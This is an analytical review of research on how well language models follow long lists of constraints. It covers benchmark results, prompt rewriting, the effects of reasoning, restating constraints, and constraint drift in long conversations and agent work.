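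The score is somewhat useful for comparing lists of the same length. Among lists of ten constraints, those with higher scores tended to have lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.37 (measured after the model had revised its responses). But a list can get a high score just because it contains a few difficult constraints. Anand and Chattaraj's formula is better for finding constraints that actually clash, because it accounts for how hard each one is alone.

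### Why a model can include 5,000 words but not satisfy eight constraints

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested far more than 20 constraints by using only one kind. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

That result is already out of date. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models scored about the same as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

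At the extremes, such as when a report had to include 4,000 specific words, the models failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output limit on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote a message that it couldn't fit in so many terms.

The same GPT-5.5 satisfies fewer than half of Vasileva's lists of seven constraints, because those constraints are of a different kind. Including "revenue" doesn't make it harder to include "logistics", and a model can work through the words one by one, but an exact word count depends on every sentence in the response. The number of constraints a model can follow therefore depends on which constraints they are. Arize warns that its test covers only the inclusion of words, though it still expects prompts with 2,000 instructions to work.

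Results are much worse when the rules are of mixed types. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 10 to 160 rules on word counts, required and forbidden words, opening and closing text, and the number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response, whether the rules came as a Markdown list, plain text, prose or a table.

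Even very good compliance with single rules could produce scores of zero, because a model that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 1.7% of its responses. Still, anyone who needs all 80 rules followed can't rely on one response to one prompt. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tested models on long instructions for agents, also found that models rarely follow them perfectly, and recommends splitting the task into several smaller ones.

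### Does the order of the list matter?

As the list grows longer, compliance changes for some models, but in different directions. The clearest evidence is from the MOSAIC benchmark in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses 21 constraints on business writing, such as a given tone, short paragraphs and required keywords. Each of its 4,000 prompts contains between one and 20 of them in shuffled order. Programs check the formal constraints, and a judge model checks the others.

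Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably than those near the end. Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with those near the end. For Claude and Gemini, compliance jumped at position 19 and fell sharply at position 20.

Purpura and colleagues averaged their results in a way that exaggerates the advantage of early positions. Every prompt has a first constraint, but only the longest lists have a 20th, and nearly all the models complied less with lists of more than 15. The average for position 1 therefore includes many short, easy lists. This could explain part of the Llama models' higher compliance with early constraints, but not the higher compliance with late ones, which appeared despite this bias. The jump at position 19 is less convincing, because only about 400 prompts have a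 19th constraint and about 200 have a 20th.

Other studies disagree about whether position matters. Elder and colleagues found no consistent pattern in lists of up to ten. Vasileva found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance, but seems to have pooled all 15 models, in which case opposite preferences would cancel out. Kutomanov reports that in IFScale, which uses much longer lists, models missed noticeably more late items than early ones at 150 to 200 instructions, but that the difference disappeared in the longest lists. A preference may also not carry over from one version of a model to the next. Llama 3 8B favoured late items in another study that Kutomanov reviews, whereas Llama 3.1 8B favoured early ones in MOSAIC.

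Kutomanov also describes work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that various kinds of models did better when the hardest constraints came first. That order is a reasonable default for someone who can't test alternatives. Grouping constraints by type is less safe. When Anand and Chattaraj did this with stacks of 20 constraints, GPT-5-mini and Gemini gained one point each, but Sonnet fell from 63% to 50%. Sonnet did just as badly when they padded the prompt without regrouping the constraints, so the new order may not have been the cause.

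Anyone able to run a test can send the same requests with the list in its usual order and in reverse, then compare how often the most important constraints hold. If one constraint holds 80% of the time in one order and 90% in the other, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 200 responses in each order. Unless a prompt will run thousands of times, it is probably better to look for pairs of constraints that clash, which one can often find by reading the list.

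## Which models gain from a structured list?

Weaker models gain more from a structured list, partly because they miss more constraints to begin with. The main evidence is the second half of Anand and Chattaraj's study, in which they had a model tidy up their random stacks of instructions. This raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning before answering improves compliance with some constraints and worsens it with others, so models that do this need to be considered separately.

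### How the rewriting works

Anand and Chattaraj call their method an instruction compiler. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the whole stack once, and every later request reuses the result. Suppose a prompt for travel advice contains these six instructions (an invented example):

- Use bullet points.
- Stay under 80 words.
- Don't say "hidden gem".
- Explain the reason for each suggestion in detail.
- Use no more than five bullets.
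- Name one museum.

Sonnet first groups the instructions by type, in a fixed order that starts with reasoning and ends with length and format. It merges any that overlap, such as the two about bullets. Where two conflict, as the detailed reasons and the word limit do here, it adds a note on which one takes priority. It then writes everything out as a numbered checklist:

- Reasoning: (1) Explain the reason for each suggestion in detail.
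- Content: (2) Name one museum.
- Word choice: (3) Don't say "hidden gem".
- Length: (4) Stay under 80 words. 1 conflicts with 4, prioritize 4.
- Format: (5) Use bullet points, five at most.
- "Before finalizing: verify EVERY numbered constraint is satisfied."

The compiler's prompt forbids adding or removing constraints, although a note that prioritizes one constraint over another comes close to removing the second. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a gentler alternative, in which a model adds a sentence to reconcile the conflicting constraints. For "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations", it adds an instruction to use precise language that still covers every necessary detail.

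Anand and Chattaraj describe the unrewritten version only as a "naive dump" of the instructions, each in its fixed wording, and don't say whether each instruction had its own line. Either way, the instructions were already short, separate statements, so the experiment compares a disorganised list with an organised one and can't show whether a list works better than prose. They also acknowledge that they didn't test a competent hand-written prompt, which might have done as well as the compiler.

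### Eleven points for one model and none for another

The researchers tested stacks of 8, 12, 16 and 20 instructions. Averaged over these sizes, constraint-level compliance changed as follows:

| Model | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 points | +7.9 to +14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 points | +1.2 to +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 points | −4.7 to +2.2 |

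The first two gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but Sonnet's small loss could easily be. Before the experiment, Anand and Chattaraj publicly predicted that the compiler would recover at least half of the lost compliance, with an effect of at least half a standard deviation. The largest effect was 0.43 standard deviations. At 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini had lost about 76 points compared with a single instruction. The compiler recovered 12 of them, raising the number of instructions the model followed from about four to about six.

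Two controls test simpler explanations for the gain. In one, the researchers padded the original stack with extra tokens. In the other, a program sorted the instructions into the compiler's order without rewording them. These are the results for 20 instructions:

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stack | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
| Padded | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
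| Sorted | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Rewritten | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |

For GPT-5-mini, the controls are convincing, since neither padding nor sorting changed compliance much. For Gemini, padding alone produced more than half of the gain. Neither control includes the compiler's last line, a general reminder to verify every constraint. In Mittal's experiment, a reminder raised o4-mini's compliance by almost six points on average, so some of GPT-5-mini's 11-point gain may come from that line, which anyone could add without a compiler.

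### Do strong models organise the list themselves?

Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already groups and prioritises the instructions as it processes the prompt, so a written structure adds nothing. Their results for Sonnet don't fit this well. If Sonnet organised the instructions by itself, sorting them shouldn't matter, yet it lowered Sonnet's compliance by almost 13 points. Sonnet's compliance was 5.9 points higher with the rewritten stack than with the sorted one, a larger gain than Gemini's 4.0. So Sonnet may benefit from the rewording but lose more from something else in the new prompt. It is unclear why padding and sorting hurt it so much.

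To test the role of model strength more directly, the researchers compared three sizes of model from each provider. The table shows the change in compliance from rewriting:

| Size | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +7.0 (Flash-Lite) | +6.0 (GPT-5-nano) | +9.0 (Haiku) |
| Middle | +5.0 (Flash) | +11.8 (GPT-5-mini) | −6.7 (Sonnet) |
| Large | −1.0 (Pro) | +4.0 (GPT-5.5) | −2.0 (Opus) |

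Every provider's smallest model gained more than its largest, but only Google's gains shrank steadily as model size increased. These figures come from one run with stacks of 20, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. For example, Sonnet's compliance with the original stacks of 20 was 60.4% in one part of the study and 62.7% in another.

Across the nine models, those that complied less with the original stack tended to gain more from rewriting it (correlation −0.85). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gain is the new score minus the old one, so a model that happened to do badly on the original stack will seem to have gained more.

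There are at least three other explanations for the pattern. One is that weak models have more room to improve. A perfect model could reach about 82% on stacks of 20. GPT-5-mini gained 11.8 points and Gemini gained 5.0, but those gains were 19% and 14% of the distance to that maximum, which is a much smaller difference. This doesn't explain why Sonnet got worse, though.

A second explanation is that the benefit comes from the strength of the model that rewrote the instructions. Sonnet did all the rewriting, and it is stronger than GPT-5-mini but probably weaker than GPT-5.5 and Opus. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite its own instructions would show whether the structure alone is enough to produce the benefit.

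The priority notes may also matter more than the structure. A stack of 20 constraints that includes the JSON instruction also contains about eight that can't be combined with it. A model that always follows the JSON instruction will fail all eight. With a note to give up JSON instead, the model can fail that one constraint and satisfy several of the others. No condition removes only the notes, so the experiment can't rule this out.

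### Other evidence on model strength

Studies of other kinds of detailed prompts often find larger gains for smaller models, but they measure accuracy rather than compliance with constraints. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts written by GPT-4o raised Llama 3.1's scores by 7.9 points at 8 billion parameters, 5.3 at 70 billion and 4.0 at 405 billion.

Whether small or large models gain more depends on how the gain is measured. *PRIME* (2026) reports that a structured prompt for algorithmic tasks raised accuracy from 24.3% to 83.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.8% to 96.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper emphasises relative improvement, which was 245% for the small model and 67% for the large one. But the large model benefited more by reduction in errors, since the prompt eliminated 91% of its errors and 79% of the small model's.

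A structured list can also hurt a strong model if its rules are bad. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave OpenAI models school maths problems with a list of four rules, including one against using common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. Without the rules, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and calculated too few bags. With the rules, it got the answer right.

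On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with the rules and 93% when simply told to think step by step, a gap of only four problems. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them. Khan concludes that such constraints become "handcuffs" for advanced models, but the rules' ban on common sense seems a likelier cause of GPT-5's lower score than the list format. It's also unclear which model Khan tested, since the version name given for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5.

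Newer models don't all respond the same way either. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that in software engineering tasks, older techniques such as worked examples did little for GPT-4o or even hurt its performance, but could still help some other recent models. The paper suggests that the difference depends on how extensively developers trained each model to follow instructions.

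*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found little sign that stronger models lose less as constraints accumulate, as they should if they were good at organising constraints for themselves. The Claude and open models satisfied a single constraint in 16% to 41% of responses. With three constraints, they satisfied all of them about a third as often as they had satisfied one, whether they had started near the top or the bottom of that range. Only the two Gemini models did clearly better, keeping about half of their original rate. However, three constraints may be too few for organisation to matter.

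### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

A reasoning model could in principle replace the compiler by listing the constraints itself and planning around them before it answers. An early study, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found that telling models to reason step by step lowered constraint-level compliance on IFEval for all but one of them. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%.

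These large losses mostly affected models that weren't trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its built-in reasoning switched on and 90.6% with it off. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning.

Li and colleagues propose that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers averaged the weights on the tokens that state the constraints:

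$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt and $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over the parts of the model that compute attention. This figure was usually lower while the model wrote its answer if the model had reasoned first.

Some of that drop is inevitable. If attention were spread evenly, adding 400 tokens of reasoning to a 100-token prompt would cut the weight on each token from 1% to 0.2%. The measure also ignores attention the model could give to constraints it has repeated in its reasoning. It's more telling that, in a small Qwen model, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse. Reasoning length had no meaningful relation to compliance, so diluted attention alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

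The researchers also trained a classifier to decide when each model should reason. This recovered much of the loss, but on IFEval, 10 of the 13 models in their results still scored lower with the classifier than with no reasoning.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison by switching built-in reasoning on and off in the same models. For five sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint satisfied by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the other way round. Four Hunyuan models, made by Tencent, either improved slightly or stayed the same overall, with even more prompts changing. The direction depended on the type of constraint:

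| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word count, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +4.5 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Sentence count, JSON, forbidden words | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Reasoning seems to help when a model has to plan the whole answer, and to hurt when one stray character breaks the rule. The Qwen3 results can't confirm this, because Senthil Kumar used them to sort the constraints into groups. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four showed the same pattern. "Planning" isn't a perfect description, though, because counting sentences requires as much planning as counting words but ended up in the neutral group.

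Longer answers account for much of the loss in precision, because they have more chances to break a rule such as a ban on commas. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers whose lengths differed by at most 30%, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6. But this comparison leaves out the answers whose length changed most, so it may understate the effect of reasoning.

Another test suggests that some of these failures begin before the model writes any reasoning. It used precision constraints that Qwen3 met with reasoning off but broke with it on. While the model processed the prompt with reasoning on, Senthil Kumar replaced one part of its internal computation with the values from reasoning-off mode, then had the model write a new response. For 52% of the failures, at least one such replacement fixed the response, and in those cases most of the other replacements worked too.

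Reasoning can help a great deal on harder constraints. In the part of ComplexIF that programs check, turning on reasoning raised the share of responses that satisfied every constraint from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for the 27B model. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Many of these constraints require planning, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, so the gains fit Senthil Kumar's pattern. But reasoning also increased the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

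Models may find it harder to follow constraints when solving maths problems, because their reasoning is mostly about the problem. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints. Compliance tended to fall as the reasoning got longer, and limiting its length improved compliance but produced more wrong answers. Model size was a poor predictor of compliance. Qwen3-14B did best, satisfying every constraint in 50.7% of responses, compared with 43.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B, with 44.1%, did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model.

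### Restating constraints inside the reasoning

If reasoning distracts a model from the constraints, one remedy is to put the constraints into the reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested this on IFEval with six open reasoning models. GPT-4o first extracted the constraints from each prompt and wrote them as a reminder, such as "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." The researchers either added this to the prompt or inserted it at the start of the model's reasoning, reworded to begin with "I should ensure". The table gives the share of responses that satisfied every constraint:

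| Model | Original prompt | Restated in prompt | Restated in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Mean | 68.6% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 74.3% |

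The second column has the most useful result for ordinary users. Restating the constraints in the prompt raised compliance by 3.9 points on average, and every model improved. The restatement added nothing new to the prompt, apart from any clarification that GPT-4o introduced, and programs checked the results. The results also show that restating constraints can help reasoning models, even though Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating a whole prompt made little difference to how often models answered correctly when they reasoned step by step.

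Putting the constraints in the reasoning added only about another point on average, and for R1-Llama-70B it worked less well than restating them in the prompt. On this benchmark, most of the benefit doesn't require intervening in the reasoning, although the paper presents that stage as a much better place to intervene. Most commercial providers also don't let users insert text into a model's reasoning.

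When the prompt restated the constraints, the two weakest models gained about three times as many points as the two strongest, mainly because they had failed more often to begin with. As a share of the responses that had originally failed, the gains ranged from 8% to 16%, with no clear trend by model strength.

Developers can get a similar effect in closed models by making the restatement part of the output. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, had GPT-4o fill in a form before answering customers. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as checking the stock when a customer asks for a drink. For each rule, the model copies out the condition and action, decides whether the condition applies, checks whether it has already taken the action, and rates the rule's relevance from 1 to 10. Only rules rated 6 or higher go on to the step that writes the reply.

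On 87 test scenarios, each run five times, GPT-4o succeeded 81.5% of the time without reasoning, 86.1% with free reasoning and 90.2% with the forms. The difference between the forms and free reasoning is fewer than four scenarios, so it could be due to chance. The forms also had an advantage because their prompts included examples of completed forms, while the prompts for free reasoning included only the expected responses. Karov and colleagues developed the forms for their own product and tested them only on GPT-4o. The forms used fewer tokens than free reasoning for selecting rules (289 against 405), but more for writing replies (596 against 330).

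Copying out a constraint doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Senthil Kumar measured how closely Qwen3's reasoning related to each constraint and found almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the model then met the planning constraints. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, call a common form of this problem "lazy reasoning". They asked for a ten-sentence article about the sounds of a city at night, in which the third word of the fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B restated the requirements, wrote that it should check them, and started the article without planning that sentence.

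Wang and colleagues trained a model to draft sentences in its reasoning and test them. In one example, the third word of the fourth sentence had to be "lights". The model first considered "under the neon lights", counted the words and found that the third was "neon", so it changed the opening to "Under neon lights".

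## Does restating the constraints help in long conversations and agent work?

Restating everything the user has asked for helps in a long conversation, but in the best-known test it recovered only 18% to 52% of the performance lost over the conversation. Giving the model one complete prompt worked much better. That test measured whether answers were correct, though, and most studies of constraint compliance over many turns have not tested restatement.

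### Why an early constraint loses force

When Laban and colleagues revealed their instructions one piece per turn (a user message and the model's reply), 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they got each instruction whole. Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models they tested more closely, fell even when an instruction was split over just two turns.

Part of the problem is the position of information in the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied two new documents per turn and the model updated a summary with citations. By the eighth turn, the newest documents received 20% of the citations, and those from turns two and three received about 8% per turn. An even split would be 12.5%. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than those from the middle turns, so models may be more likely to follow a constraint in the opening message than one the user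 mentions in passing at turn three. The same task had a limit of 300 words, which models often exceeded in the split conversations. The researchers trimmed the overlong summaries before scoring them, so the scores don't reflect this failure.

Models also build on their own earlier answers. If a user asks for a function before explaining all the requirements, a model will often guess the rest, and it may keep that guess even after a later message contradicts it. In programming and maths conversations, the average final score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of that difference may come from the kind of problem. But even correct programs were 27% longer when the requirements were split across messages, possibly because they still contained code left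 over from earlier guesses.

Later requests can also make a model less likely to follow a constraint that is still in its context. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models develop research proposals from a brief with five to eight hard constraints. Judge models then decided whether each final proposal respected all of them. Of the proposals written in a single turn, 33.2% stretched or broke at least one constraint. Extra turns alone did no measurable harm, since the figure was 31.3% after six turns in which the user mostly just wrote "Continue." It rose to 53.2% when the user instead kept asking for something more novel or harder to criticise.

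### A final recap and a running list

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating what the user had said. In RECAP, the conversation runs as before, then a final message lists every piece of the instruction and the model answers again. In SNOWBALL, every message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. For the snowball problem, the third message would contain the question, the coming fight with the sister and the rate of 20 snowballs an hour.

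The table shows average scores on four tasks: Python functions, database queries, tool calls and school maths.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt (FULL) | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once as bullet points (CONCAT) | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap (RECAP) | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| A running list at every turn (SNOWBALL) | 61.8 | 65.3 |

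The final recap closed 44% of the gap to the complete prompt for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. The running list closed 31% for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The paper's figure for the running list is 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The running list is more realistic, since a program that manages a conversation can't predict which turn will be the last.

The comparison between RECAP and CONCAT is the most informative one here. RECAP's last message contains the same pieces as the CONCAT prompt, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with RECAP and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The difference was the conversation above that message, which included the model's own wrong answers, and repeating the instruction doesn't remove those. RECAP even had an advantage, because it gave the model an extra attempt after the split conversation had ended.

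When a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one is therefore likely to work better than a reminder. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything it has been told, then pasting the result into a new chat. They base this on the CONCAT scores and didn't test it directly. People had checked every list used in CONCAT, but a summary the model writes after a conversation has gone wrong could easily include its own assumptions as if the user had asked for them, so it is worth reading before reuse.

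### Why some retrieval systems recovered fully

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated both tests with systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. One question was when the *Real Housewives* series began in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. In the version split into turns, the user first asks when a certain series started, then says it is *The Real Housewives*, then mentions the largest city of a state, and finally names WEKL. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B gave the start date of the New York series at the second turn and reached the right series, Atlanta, only at the fourth.

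The researchers measured how much of the loss each kind of restatement recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score with restatement} - \text{split score}}{\text{complete-question score} - \text{split score}}$$

The experiments covered three language models and seven search methods. When the search used only the user's latest message, RECAP recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, and 7% to 39% with the other four methods. SNOWBALL recovered 94% to 117% with the same three methods and 38% to 49% with three of the others. With the remaining method, a standard keyword search called BM25, SNOWBALL's running list gave worse results than no restatement.

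The methods that recovered fully use a language model to pick out names or keywords before searching. The other four search with the message's wording or a numerical representation of it. That wording works less well after the split because the restated question is a list of chatty fragments, such as "I'm trying to find out when a certain series started". With BM25, the original question retrieved 45.6% of the passages needed for the answer, compared with 18.6% for the list of fragments. So restatement can't fully restore these methods' performance unless someone also rewrites the fragments as a proper question.

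The recoveries above 100% reflect small gains. Averaged over all ten models in the study, the three successful methods had lost only about four to seven points out of 100, so a 123% recovery is a score about a point above that of the complete question. The scoring also favors recaps because it counts the best answer in a conversation. A recap adds an attempt that can't lower the score, whereas the complete question gets only one attempt.

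Better searching wouldn't solve the whole problem either. In conversations where the search had found every necessary passage, models still scored 11.6 points lower than with the complete question. The loss ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19.0 for Qwen3 14B.

### When the model repeats the brief itself

Neither of those studies scored compliance with constraints such as a word limit. Kruthof did, and one of the study's four conditions comes close to restatement:

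- a single answer
- six turns in which the user mostly says "Continue."
- six turns of pressure to improve the proposal
- the same pressure, with a pause for reflection after turns two and four

Kruthof describes the pauses as "re-eliciting" the brief, which suggests that the model, not the user, restates it. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 mini checked the proposal after each of the first five turns and, if it found a clear violation, added a warning that named the constraint. The table gives the share of final proposals that stretched or broke a constraint even though the model could still recite the brief correctly.

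| Model | Pressure only | With pauses | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% | 97.4% |

Qwen responded to the pauses but not to the warnings, and Flash-Lite did the reverse. Llama hardly responded to either. Each warning figure is based on only 37 or 38 proposals, so only Flash-Lite's drop of 26 points is clearly more than chance. A stricter judge scored Sonnet, so its figures aren't comparable with the others'. Sonnet's output limit also cut off many answers. Among the complete ones, the pauses seemed to help more, with 11 failures in 20 against 26 in 26.

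Human ratings of a sample of the proposals were similarly mixed. Raters found an outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure and in 10 of 28 written with pauses, practically the same rate. The share of constraints either violated or stretched was 24.8% under pressure and 14.0% with pauses.

These results don't isolate the effect of restatement, because in every condition the models had standing instructions to end each answer by restating the objective and going through a checklist of the constraints. The pauses therefore measure only the effect of a further reminder.

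The checklists also show how a restatement can go wrong when the model writes it. One brief, for a study of measles outbreaks, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. In its first answer, Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 instead. It copied the wrong figure into every later checklist and marked the constraint as satisfied each time. Yet when asked separately after turn five to reproduce the brief word for word, it correctly wrote 10,000. A reminder that copied the user's original text would at least have included the correct figure.

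Failure rates also varied by type of constraint. Across all four conditions, the five commercial models failed to satisfy prohibitions in 2.5% of checks, compared with 5.3% for minimum sample sizes, 8.8% for required data sources and 19.8% for limits on resources such as a budget. The last figure is based on only seven constraints. A budget may be harder to respect because every addition to a proposal uses some of it, whereas a model breaks a ban on a method only by using that method. Under pressure, the failure rate rose to 25.7% for resource limits and 3.6% for prohibitions, but the study found no clear evidence that pressure affects some types more than others.

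### Constraints over fifty turns

Six turns is short for a working conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user asks a new question each turn and earlier constraints stay in force. The constraints, such as a ban on pronouns or a demand that every response be snarky, came from real chats. A judge model checked each response.

When the user gave one constraint at the start, the share of compliant responses fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. With three constraints at the start, it fell by 38%. When the user started with one and added two more later, it fell by 63%, partly because the models went from following one constraint to following three. But even at turn 11, when both groups had three constraints, the models that had received theirs five turns apart did worse than those that had received all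 three at once. This supports collecting scattered constraints into one list.

*SEQUOR* doesn't test restatement, because none of its scenarios repeats an old constraint, but one scenario hints that restatement could work. In it, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, and each time compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The length of the conversation evidently didn't stop models from following a constraint they had just received. But a new constraint has an advantage over a repeated one, because the conversation doesn't yet contain any answers that break it. Researchers could measure this advantage by repeating the original constraint at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41 and comparing the results with those for new constraints.

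A constraint from the first turn might also fail at the fiftieth because it is no longer in the model's input. When a conversation outgrew the amount of text a model could take in, the researchers dropped the oldest part, which could include the constraint. Repeating the constraint would help in that case. Dropped text can't explain every failure, because compliance also fell by 27% in a mixed scenario where every active constraint had appeared within the last 15 turns. In that scenario, compliance fell by 9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall.

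### Reminders for agents

An agent's history fills up with tool results and its own intermediate work, so even more text competes with an early rule. But few studies have tested restatement directly. Gloaguen and colleagues compared coding agents with and without AGENTS.md files, which can't show whether repeating a file's rules during a job would help. Kruthof's small pilot with coding briefs compared single answers with answers under pressure, so it doesn't settle the question either. Karov and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had GPT-4o fill in a form that made it copy out the relevant rules before each reply. The form did slightly better than free reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance.

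Handa and Azad tested Plan-on-Graph, an agent-like search method in which a language model breaks the question into smaller goals and plans the search. When the question was split across several messages and the planner received all the messages so far, the method's score fell by 6.1%. When the planner received only the latest message, the score fell by 29.9%, the largest drop of any method. A system that passes work from one model call to the next should therefore pass on the full request, not just the newest part. Plan-on-Graph is hard to recommend, since it needed about 22 planning calls for a complete question and still scored no better than the keyword search.

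Repeating a list at every turn also gets expensive, because a model normally processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. A list of *L* tokens that appears once at the start of a conversation of *T* turns adds *LT* tokens of processing in total. If every turn adds another copy, the total is

$$L\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a 200-token list is restated in each of 50 turns and every copy stays in the conversation, the model processes 255,000 tokens of constraints in total, compared with 10,000 if the list is stated only once at the start. These totals don't account for any discount on text the provider has already processed. Software that manages the conversation can avoid most of the extra tokens by deleting the previous copy whenever it inserts a new one.

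Deleting old copies also helps when the user changes their mind. SNOWBALL repeats everything the user has said, which was safe in Laban and colleagues' test because no later message withdrew an earlier one. In real work, such a list would keep outdated constraints alongside the new ones, so a person or program has to update it to contain only the constraints that currently apply.

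## How can failures on single constraints guide their wording?

A record of failures shows which constraints need attention, but rewording a constraint helps only if its wording caused the failure. In one experiment, the same model's compliance ranged from 17% to 72% across four wordings with the same meaning. Researchers who had a model automatically reword failing constraints report average gains of about five points. Those estimates are probably too high, and some of the rewrites changed what the user had asked for.

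### Why coding agents miss constraints

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 358 programming tasks with constraints attached, such as changing files in only one folder, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or reporting every command they ran. Nine of the models were tested in two scaffolds (software that lets a model run commands and edit files). Seven of the models, each in both scaffolds, failed 20,726 checks in total, and a language model sorted these failures into six categories. The last column of the table is an inference, because the researchers didn't test any remedies.

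| Category | Share | Typical case | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | 38.2% | The agent makes no attempt to follow the constraint | A more explicit wording or a better position |
| Deprioritised | 21.9% | The agent breaks the constraint to make the program work | A note on which requirement comes first |
| Partial compliance | 14.5% | The agent reports its test results but not its commands | Splitting the constraint |
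| Misunderstood | 13.3% | The agent applies the constraint to the wrong files | A clearer wording |
| Scaffold interference | 6.9% | The scaffold cuts the constraint from the model's input | A change to the scaffold |
| Capability limit | 5.2% | The agent tries to comply but writes faulty code | A stronger model or an easier task |

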